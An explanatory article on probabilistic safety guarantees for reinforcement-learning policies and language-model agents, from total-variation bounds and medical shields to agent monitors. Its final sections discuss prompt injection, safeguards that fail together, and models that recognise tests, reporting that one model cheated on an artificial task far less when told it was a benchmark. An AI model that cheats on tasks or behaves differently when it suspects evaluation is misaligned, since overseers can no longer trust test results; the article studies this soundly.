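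These environments are hard to tell apart from a single episode. Bian and Abate show that an observer who sees one episode and guesses which of two equally likely environments produced it is right with probability at most $\frac12+\frac12 d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of whole episodes. At a distance of 0.095, that is at most 54.8%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

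For expected costs, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma from 2002. Lobel and Parr found that its usual proof overcounts, because it treats a further share $\eta$ of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. With a discount factor of 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and $\eta=0.01$, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, and the old bound allows an error of 99. Their bound allows 50 and cannot be improved. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how developers train simulators, not from sharper analysis of the gap.

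### Why η is seldom known

Measuring $\eta$ requires data from the deployed environment. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single transition probability to within 0.001 takes about 1.5 million visits to the same state, and $\eta$ covers every state and action. A tester who could collect that much data would do better to test the policy directly in the deployed environment.

Without a fixed episode length, no algorithm can estimate the total variation distance between two Markov chains from sampled runs, even if it knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, as Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*. They consider a process that prints the letters a and b with equal probability, and another that prints b slightly more often. However small the difference, a long enough run reveals it, so the distance between their infinite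 runs is 1. But any algorithm that stops after a finite number of letters will mistake a sufficiently small difference for none.

Total variation can also be large when the change is harmless. If a deterministic robot ends each step a micrometre further along than its simulator predicts, the real and simulated distributions of its next position have no outcome in common, so $\eta=1$. Random noise makes $\eta$ smaller, but if the robot's position after a step has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a shift of 25 micrometres in its mean already gives $\eta=0.001$.

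A tester can relax the requirement that $\eta$ hold everywhere and keep the bound valid by replacing $T\eta$ with the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the average distance in the states that the tested policy visits. If wet patches change the transition probabilities by 0.1 but the robot spends only 1% of its steps on them, 100 steps add 0.1, whereas using the largest distance would add 10. The tester still has to know where the wet patches are and how slippery they are.

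### Patients the policy never met

How much safety a policy loses in practice depends on whether the changes matter for the task. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss in policies that recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients. They divided the patients into nine groups by age (child, adolescent or adult) and by diabetes type and treatment (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one). For each group, they trained policies on a single patient with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, then tested them on nine other patients, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

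The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For seven of the eight algorithms, it was 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points lower for new patients than for the training patients. Those seven kept it above the 80% target for the training patients but not for the new ones.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
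| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

A drop of ten percentage points is 2.4 hours a day. PCPO did not get worse, but its score was already low. Training on one patient per group is an extreme case, and a more varied training set would probably narrow the gap. Episodes also lasted one day in training and seven in the evaluation, so the longer runs may explain some of the drop.

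Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the policy's proposed actions before they reach the patient. The shield pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every available meal size and uses a learned model to forecast the patient's glucose for each pair. It then lowers the probability of actions whose forecasts look dangerous. The model adapts to each patient's recent history, but the policy stays the same.

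On type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised time in range by 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO. The gains were smaller for type 1 patients (8.1 and 4.7 points) and type 2 patients without a pump (4.5 and 5.2). Averaged over all eight algorithms, the gains were 4.5, 7.8 and 4.4 points for the three diabetes types. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It gave too much insulin for high glucose, then food for the resulting low, and the patient's glucose swung back and forth.

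The forecasting shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its glucose model. If the model has probability at most $a$ of overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at some point in a forecast, then an action whose forecast stays above 80 mg/dL keeps the patient above 70 with probability at least $1-a$. But for a new patient, $a$ is as uncertain as the patient's response to insulin. A week also contains 84 two-hour forecasts, so the union bound allows a total risk of up to $84a$. In the experiments, the shielded system could still choose dangerous actions, and the shield paused its forecasts when glucose was between 60 and 80.

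A simulator is well suited to finding failures like these because nobody gets hurt and researchers can vary one factor at a time. If a policy fails on simulated patients with slightly different insulin sensitivity, its developers have good reason not to trust it on real ones. Success is weaker evidence, because simulated patients differ only in ways the simulator's designers thought of. Kwon and colleagues list unannounced meals and acute stress among the events that could invalidate the shield's forecasts.

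### Sampling environments as well as episodes

The number of patients tested limits what a tester can claim about patients in general, however many episodes are run, as with the 20 road layouts tested 50 times each. A policy that proved safe for nine randomly chosen patients could still be unsafe for up to 28% of all patients, by the Clopper–Pearson formula at 95% confidence.

In practice the tester doesn't know for certain that the policy is safe in any of the nine environments, because each verdict rests on a finite number of episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues combine the two sources of error in one certificate. They call each environment a task and state their theorem for performance, but it carries over directly to violations.

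Let $q$ be the highest violation probability that is acceptable in any one environment. The tester draws $n$ environments, runs the policy for several episodes in each, and calculates an upper limit on the violation probability there. Each limit may be wrong with probability $\beta$. Let $k$ be the number of environments whose limit exceeds $q$, and choose any whole number $K$ from 0 to $n-k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy exceeds $q$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all environments, where $\varepsilon$ solves

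$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{n+1}-\Pr(V<K).$$

$V$ represents the number of correct limits among the environments that passed, and has a binomial distribution with $n-k$ trials and success probability $1-\beta$. The left side is the Clopper–Pearson sum, with $n-K$ environments counted as failures. The right side is the failure budget that remains after allowing for wrong limits. Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ lets the tester pick the best $K$ after seeing the data. If the right side is not positive, that $K$ gives no certificate.

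For example, suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes in each of 200 environments and sees no violations. With $\beta=0.0001$, the limit in every environment is 0.0092. With $\delta=0.01$, the best choice is $K=198$, which gives $\varepsilon=0.072$. The tester can state with 99% confidence that at least 92.8% of new environments have a violation probability below 1%. More episodes per environment would lower the 1% but barely raise the 92.8%. Even if the tester knew all 200 violation probabilities exactly, up to 2.3% of environments could still be unacceptable.

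A test with fewer episodes is enough for someone who cares only about the next episode in a new environment. With one episode in each of 200 environments and no violations, the upper limit on the chance of a violation is 0.023. But the limit is the same for a robot that fails 2% of the time in every warehouse and one that always fails in 2% of warehouses. The difference matters to a warehouse owner, whose robot might fail every time, and the two-layer certificate addresses it.

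Schnitzer and colleagues tested their certificates on a grid world with slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots of varying mass and size, and a navigation task with varying instructions. They compared each certificate with an estimate from 10 million episodes. Averaged over ten repetitions, the certified level of safety never exceeded this estimate, and it came closest for the safest policies. Ten repetitions are too few to check a 1% error rate, so the confidence level depends on the proof. The experiments show that the certificates are tight enough to be useful. On the grid world they were tighter than those from an earlier method that builds a model of the environment, especially on a larger grid.

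The theorem assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the distributions differ, but no kind of environment is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the fraction of unacceptable environments in deployment is at most $C\varepsilon$. With $C=3$, the 7.2% in the example becomes 21.6%. No finite $C$ works if deployment includes a kind of environment that the test could never have drawn. A real warehouse is not a draw from a distribution of simulated ones, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality to future work.

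### Drift during deployment

An environment can also change while the policy is in use, as traffic grows or brakes wear out. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) describes the current conditions by a vector of numbers, the context. If the context moves a distance $d$ from the one in which the policy had violation probability $p_0$, then

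$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le p_0+Ld .$$

The constant $L$ measures how sensitive safety is to the context. The bound assumes that transition probabilities and safety costs are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in context. Tomashevskiy gives only a proof sketch, but the total-variation bound supplies much of the missing argument. If the transition probabilities change by at most $\ell d$ in total variation, the violation probability of a $T$-step episode rises by at most $T\ell d$, so $L=T\ell$ is enough when the definition of a violation stays the same.

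An engineer who knew $L$ and the speed of the drift could use the formula to calculate when a certificate expires. A limit of 0.003 that grows by 0.0001 a day reaches 0.01 after 70 days. But safety can change abruptly. As a floor gets wetter, a robot's stopping distance grows smoothly, but the robot goes from never hitting an obstacle to always hitting it once that distance exceeds two metres. If nothing in the system is random, no finite $L$ describes this jump. Drift such as snowfall also affects every car in a city on the same day, which makes it a shared cause of violations across the fleet.

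Tomashevskiy's method does not need $L$. One neural network estimates the context from recent steps, and another forecasts how much the context will change. If the forecast change is larger than those the policy recovered from quickly during calibration, the method tightens its safety threshold and replaces risky actions. In a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic, it lowered the violation rate from 0.069 to 0.044, measured in the 1,000 steps after a change and averaged over ten training runs.

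This figure is weak evidence of recovery from a single change, because the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further changes. Without the method, the violation rate was almost the same 3,000 to 5,000 steps later, at 0.070. The paper also doesn't fully analyze driving performance, so some of the gain could come from cars that merge too cautiously to be useful.

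### States that training rarely reached

The total-variation bound counts an episode as a violation as soon as the deployed environment departs from the tested one. If the chance of a later violation is at most $r$ wherever the departure leaves the agent, the added term shrinks to $r\,[1-(1-\eta)^T]$. With $r=0.1$, the 0.095 from the earlier example becomes 0.0095. Developers can try to lower $r$ by training the policy in states it would otherwise seldom reach.

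*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses probabilistic barrier certificates to find such states. A barrier certificate is a function that is non-negative on a region of states from which the policy should remain safe. In the probabilistic version, the policy may leave the region or violate the constraint with a small probability, which the researchers bound from sampled trajectories.

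The developers build two regions from the same trajectories, one using a strict definition of safety and the other a generous one. The data give the least information about states that are in the generous region but outside the strict one. A neural network that has learned to compress and reconstruct observations generates more such states. The developers then continue training from starting points that lead to these states, and recalculate the bounds.

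The table gives lower and upper bounds on the violation probability for two standard simulated tasks, controlling a four-legged robot and balancing a pole on a cart. Each pair of bounds comes from 1,000 trajectories, with an allowed error probability of 0.001.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the second phase | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
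| Training against an adversary | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Training on poorly explored states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

The targeted training clearly did better than the same amount of ordinary training, although its advantage over adversarial training was small. An upper bound of 0.15 is far too high for most safety uses. The bounds assume that deployed trajectories have the same distribution as the sampled ones, so they do not apply to $r$ in a changed environment. The bounds are a reason to expect a more robust policy, but the tester would still have to check it under the new conditions.

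### From simulator to robot

Developers train many robots in simulation, where crashes do no damage, so the robots' policies run in a new environment from the first day of use. One way to handle the difference between the two environments is to measure it in metres or degrees instead of total variation, so that a difference of a micrometre counts as small. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) estimates how far a simple mathematical model's predictions can be from the average behaviour of a detailed simulator, for each state and action. An engineer can then design a controller that tolerates errors of that size.

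When the researchers ran a controller from an earlier method that ignored randomness in the simulator, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision. Their own guarantee requires known bounds on the simulator's variance and on how quickly its behaviour changes from state to state. The proof also bounds the sampling error separately for each state and action, so a guarantee for all of them at once would mean splitting the failure probability among them. The "real" system in this work is also a simulator, which the researchers assume is close to reality.

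*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound of the same form as Tomashevskiy's. If a policy meets a cost limit under every simulated setting, its expected cost on the real robot is at most that limit plus a constant times the expected error in the estimated settings. Here, data from the real robot can shrink the added term by improving the estimate. The bound assumes that one of the simulated settings matches the real robot, so it does not cover a loose wheel that the simulator cannot represent.

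Real trials avoid that assumption, but they are slow. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval for real performance. A simple way is to repeat each real trial in the simulator and count the trials in which the real robot violates the constraint but the simulated one does not. The real violation probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability of such a mismatch.

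Suppose a robot violates its constraint in 20 of 100 real trials, and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly. The real trials alone give an upper limit of 0.28 on the violation probability at 95% confidence. The 100 trials without a mismatch also limit the mismatch probability to 0.03. If a very large number of simulated runs puts the simulated violation rate at 0.20, adding the two gives a combined limit of 0.23. Simulation doesn't lower the limit for a safe robot, because 100 real trials without a violation already give a limit of 0.03, and the mismatch term alone is just as large.

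Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, tests a new policy on data from the real environment without running the policy there. The data are episodes from a safe older policy that is already deployed. Tangri and Calliess train a candidate in simulation, reweight the older policy's episodes to estimate the candidate's expected cost, and deploy it only if an upper confidence bound on that cost is within the limit. A poor simulator cannot invalidate this test, but it produces candidates that are unsafe or only just safe, which fail or need more data to pass.

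This replaces a change of environment with a change of policy, so the problem of large weights returns. Dejavu caps the weights, and its guarantee assumes that the cap never takes effect. In three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR, a competing method that deploys policies without testing them, also stayed safe, but its safety penalty needed tuning for each production environment. All the production environments were simulated, and Dejavu's guarantee assumes that their dynamics stay fixed.

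A safeguard that relies on only a few sensor readings can also work without any estimate of the gap. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a trial of a shield that monitors the laser distance sensor on a real wheeled robot. The researchers had verified the shield's behaviour over a specified range of readings, so a new room layout does not invalidate the verification. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, while 27.8% of episodes without it ended in a collision. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes either way.

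The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 18 clean episodes alone would only support a limit of 0.15 on the collision probability. Any stronger claim depends on the verification, which requires calibrated sensors. If dust on the laser makes a wall look further away than it is, the shield will let the robot drive into it.

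## Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model carries out tasks by writing text and calling tools, for example to search the web, edit files or issue refunds. A session, which runs from the user's request to the agent's last action, is an episode. Each message or tool call is a step, and a rule such as "never issue a refund over £100 without approval" is a constraint. The policy is the model plus the instructions, tools and settings that its operator has fixed. The environment includes the user, the files and the websites.

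The product formula for a trajectory also applies to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a distribution that depends on the text so far, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A tester could therefore run 1,000 sessions, count those that break a rule and calculate a Clopper–Pearson limit. The safety test in HC-RLHF already treats a prompt and its response as one episode.

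Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard PAC theory does not apply directly to these agents. They propose three safeguards for systems such as a care-home robot: one checks the robot's plan against instructions and policies, one checks that the robot is certified for its surroundings, and one controls its movements. They want to bound the probability that all three work, but they see three obstacles. Each step depends on earlier context, combining estimates for several safeguards increases uncertainty, and safeguards that share a language model can fail together.

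### Steps and sessions

Steps within a session are dependent, and this dependence is harder to handle than a robot's because the agent's context keeps the earlier messages. As long as nothing drops out of the context, the first message can still affect the hundredth, so mixing bounds don't help. Martingale bounds remain valid but limit only the average risk along the observed path.

However, a tester who records one outcome per session does not need the steps within it to be independent. Sessions are i.i.d. if the tester draws each task independently from the same distribution, keeps the model and its settings fixed, and resets the agent's memory, files and accounts before each session.

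A model with fixed weights and settings has the same distribution of plans whenever it gets the same instructions, just as throws of a die are i.i.d. even though their results differ. Random token sampling therefore does not make the agent non-stationary, although Bensalem and colleagues say it does because identical instructions may lead to different plans. The distribution can change if the provider updates the model, and then, as they point out, the tester has to estimate everything again from new sessions.

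Their most precise formula needs conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second safeguard works when the first has worked. Independent sessions provide these too. If the first safeguard worked in 950 of 1,000 sessions, those 950 sessions are independent trials of the second safeguard.

Sessions are often not independent. An agent may read notes it saved in earlier sessions, or two sessions may edit the same database. Running the same tasks repeatedly creates the same design effect as reusing road layouts. An assistant that runs for months without a reset has only one session, so Bensalem and colleagues' objection applies fully.

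In the 2026 workshop paper *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang likewise warn that Hoeffding's bound is less reliable when interactions are correlated. Their experiments are weak evidence of how large this problem is. They report a margin of 0.029 for 1,200 coding tasks, but their formula gives 0.039.

### Combining safeguards

Adding up separate limits increases uncertainty, as it does with several constraints. A tester can avoid this by counting the sessions in which any safeguard fails. Adding up limits is necessary only when nobody can test the parts together, for instance because different suppliers make them.

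If one language model runs several safeguards, the same misleading prompt may defeat them all. Three safeguards that each fail in 1% of sessions would all fail together in one session in a million if their failures were independent, but could do so in as many as 1% of sessions if the same prompts defeat all three.

| How failures coincide | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never together | 3% | 0 |
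| Independently | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

Bensalem and colleagues say that positive correlation makes their bounds too pessimistic but leaves them valid. In their design, each safeguard covers a different danger, so the system is safe only if all three work. Correlated failures therefore reduce the number of unsafe sessions, because the safeguards fail in the same 1% of sessions instead of in different ones.

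Safeguards can also serve as backups for each other. A harmful request might have to get past the model's own refusal, a filter and a monitor, any one of which could stop it. Shared failures are dangerous in this arrangement. If each safeguard fails in one session in a hundred, someone who assumed independence would expect harm in one session in a million, but the true rate could be as high as one in a hundred because all three could fail in the same sessions.

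One of the paper's own formulas goes wrong when failures coincide. With $F_i$ for the failure of safeguard $i$, it amounts to

$$\Pr(\text{safe})\ge 1-\sum_i\Pr(F_i)+\sum_{i<j}\Pr(F_i\cap F_j).$$

The exact probability is the right side minus the chance that all three fail, so the right side is an upper bound, not a lower one. If the safeguards always fail together, in 1% of sessions, the right side equals $1-0.03+0.03=1$, which would certify the system as perfectly safe even though the true probability is 0.99. Leaving out any one of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound, which in this example is exactly 0.99.

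### Predicting violations during a session

In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) try to predict, while an agent is running, whether its session is about to go wrong. An operator cannot determine this from a violation rate.

An agent's full state includes its whole context, which rarely repeats, so nobody can count how often one state follows another. ProbGuard replaces the full state with a few yes-or-no facts that an expert chooses. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. These three facts give at most eight states.

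The method counts transitions between these states in recorded runs and uses the counts to estimate a Markov chain. In one example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is about 17%. The method adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that it doesn't treat unseen ones as impossible. During a session, a monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

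The PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the recorded runs, the chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. It holds for a chain with $|S|$ states if the number of recorded visits to each state $i$ satisfies

$$n_i\ge(1.1\,B)^2\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\Big(\max_j\Big|\frac12-\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\Big|-\frac{2\varepsilon}3\Big)^2\right].$$

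Here $n_{ij}$ counts the transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, and $B$ measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow when the monitor calculates the risk over a whole session.

For household tasks, Wang and Wei found values of $B$ from 1 to 481 and said that 530 to 100,000 runs are required, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The upper figure looks too low, because at $B=481$ the formula requires about 13 million visits to every state. With 100,000 runs, each run would have to visit every state about 130 times.

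For simulated cars, $B$ was between 10 million and 100 million, because a car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and Wei therefore use a weaker guarantee for cars, which covers only the property being monitored and takes 185 to 1,016 runs. Estimating a single probability to within 0.1 by direct count also takes 185 runs under Hoeffding's two-sided inequality. The chain therefore takes at least as much data as a direct count, but it gives a prediction at every step.

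Wang and Wei used only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so none of these PAC guarantees applies to the monitors they tested. They acknowledge this and present the results as evidence of practical usefulness. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns the agent, $\theta=0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |
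| Stops the agent, $\theta=0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, $\theta=0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the agent worked better on both measures than stopping it at $\theta=0.5$. The strictest monitor prevented most unsafe outcomes but also kept the agent from completing most of its work.

In the driving simulations, where the driver was not a language model, the monitor warned before every violation. With $\theta=0.7$, the earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. With $\theta=0.3$, it raised no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

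Even with enough data, the guarantee would cover only sessions whose tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It also assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain. If a robot that has forgotten the stove once is more likely to forget it again, and the abstract state does not record the first lapse, more runs will not correct the estimate. The guarantee also does not cover what happens after a warning, because the warning changes the agent's behaviour and the chain describes an agent that never received one.

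### Harmful responses to one prompt

The i.i.d. assumption is easiest to satisfy when a tester sends the same prompt to a fixed model many times, each time in a new conversation. The only randomness then comes from token sampling, which the software performs afresh for each response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability of a harmful response in this setting.

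The experiments sent small open models requests such as how to make an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per experiment. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave no harmful response in any test, and the upper limit on its probability of giving one was usually 0.264, which is the limit that 12 clean responses would give. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B had lower limits on a similar request, between 0.038 and 0.052, mostly because its responses were shorter and more of them fit within the budget.

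Sampling cannot give a lower bound above zero until a harmful response appears, so Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses directly. All possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. The search starts with likely branches for which the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful responses. The probabilities of the harmful branches it finds add up to a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful response. This bound needs no $\delta$ because it is a sum of known probabilities. If the search misses harmful branches, the bound is lower but still correct.

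For Llama at a standard randomness setting, the search gave a lower bound of about $4\times10^{-7}$, while the upper limit from sampling was 0.052. The true probability could lie anywhere between them, a range of five orders of magnitude. A lower bound can show that a model misses a safety target but not that it meets one.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful responses they found rule out certifying the model as safe. This is right if the requirement is zero risk, but for Phi-4 the lower bound on risk at the same setting was about $2\times10^{-14}$, which is compatible with a rate as low as one harmful response in 44 trillion.

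These bounds cover one model's responses to one prompt, with fixed sampling settings and a fixed maximum length. They also depend on how the tester defines harm. In three of the four experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. A tester who only wants an upper limit on the average rate of harm across prompts can draw prompts independently and generate one response to each, as with one episode per environment.

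### The number of responses before an unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give each prompt its own prediction. They define the time-to-unsafe-sampling $T$ as the number of responses a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. For a new prompt $X$, their method calculates a number $\hat L(X)$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data,

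$$\Pr\big(T\ge\hat L(X)\mid\text{data}\big)\ge1-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the prediction should be low enough for at least 90% of new prompts.

A separate model first learns to predict $T$ from the text of a prompt. The method then checks these predictions on held-out prompts and lowers them until at most a fraction $\alpha$ are too high. Checking a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response would take about a million responses, so the method checks only a random subset of the prompts, generates only as many responses as the prediction calls for, and caps that number. It weights each checked prompt by $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the prompt would be checked, to account for similar prompts that it skipped.

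As in importance sampling, large weights weaken the guarantee. With $n$ held-out prompts and a largest weight of $\gamma$, the guaranteed probability falls to

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

For 20,000 prompts, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.87 if every prompt has weight 1, and 0.72 if the largest weight is 10.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete about 100,000 sentence openings. They generated about 30 million responses and used an automatic classifier to identify the toxic ones. The predictions were low enough for close to 90% of the test prompts at every budget. All five repetitions used the same split of the prompts into training and test sets, so they show that the method is stable but provide little evidence about $\delta$.

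The guarantee requires i.i.d. prompts, but successive responses to the same prompt may depend on each other in any way. It can therefore cover a user who keeps rewording a request until the model complies, as long as the held-out data include the same kind of repeated rewording. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so if a developer treats the prompts with the highest predictions as safe, the predictions for that group may be wrong much more than 10% of the time. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the prompts people send can change over time, which would undermine the guarantee.

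### Users who adapt

Users change their behaviour in response to a model, whereas the slipperiness of a warehouse floor does not depend on whether a robot has passed its safety test. As users come to trust an agent, they may give it harder tasks and wider permissions. Suppose 10% of test sessions involve payments, and the agent breaks a rule in 1% of those sessions and in no others. The overall violation probability is 0.1%. If users later rely on the agent for payments in half of all sessions, this probability rises to 0.5%, even though the model has not changed.

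Attackers adapt much faster, because they look for the inputs that cause violations. If exactly one of 1,000 equally common prompts always makes the agent break a rule, a random user has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, while an attacker who has found that prompt succeeds every time. If the attacker posts the prompt online, many sessions fail for the same reason, so they also stop being independent.

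Developers measure part of this risk with prompt-injection tests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection benchmark.

Even a low success rate can be a problem if attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

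A tester can account for attackers who adapt by treating each attacker's entire campaign as one episode. The outcomes are independent if the attackers are drawn independently and do not share what they learn. The resulting limit covers attackers with similar skills and the same number of attempts, but not someone who later invents a better method.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and act differently. The policy is the same in testing and deployment, but test sessions contain clues that real ones lack, so the two distributions of sessions differ. Running more test sessions does not remove this difference, because they contain the same clues.

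In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust the model's behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real situation. The company said the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the extreme scenarios in these tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Anthropic's 2026 documents describe the same problem in newer models. Anthropic reported that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, but that this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had significant rates of test awareness, which it did not always mention. A tester who reads only the model's messages would miss some of these cases.

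*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more specific measurement from the system card (safety report) for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

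These percentages do not show whether the model behaved better or worse because of the test. A model might follow rules more carefully when it expects a grade, or break them because it believes nobody can get hurt. cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose awareness affects a fraction $r$ of test sessions, and the other sessions are representative of deployment. Even if all the violations occurred in those other sessions, their violation probability would be at most

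$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-r}.$$

The tester would have to multiply the upper limit by 1.75 if $r=0.43$ and by 20 if $r=0.95$. But the calculation requires a detector that finds every affected session. It also fails if the model recognises mainly the most dangerous scenarios, because the remaining sessions would then be safer than real use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on behaviour directly. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's more widely available version of Mythos 5.2, with the same underlying model and extra safeguards. peralice gave it a task that it could complete by cheating, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

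peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. The 34% is not a deployment rate either, since the model may have suspected a test without being told. Still, the effect would be large enough to invalidate a certificate. A tester who ran 1,000 sessions with the extra sentence and saw cheating in 7% of them would calculate a Hoeffding limit of 0.109, less than a third of the rate without that sentence.

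Operators can avoid artificial tests by auditing a random sample of real sessions. The sessions need not be independent of each other, because drawing them at random is enough to support an estimate for all past sessions. If 1,000 randomly chosen sessions contain no violations, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all sessions in that period had one. This works only if the auditor can recognise a violation from the records, and it finds violations only after they may have caused harm.
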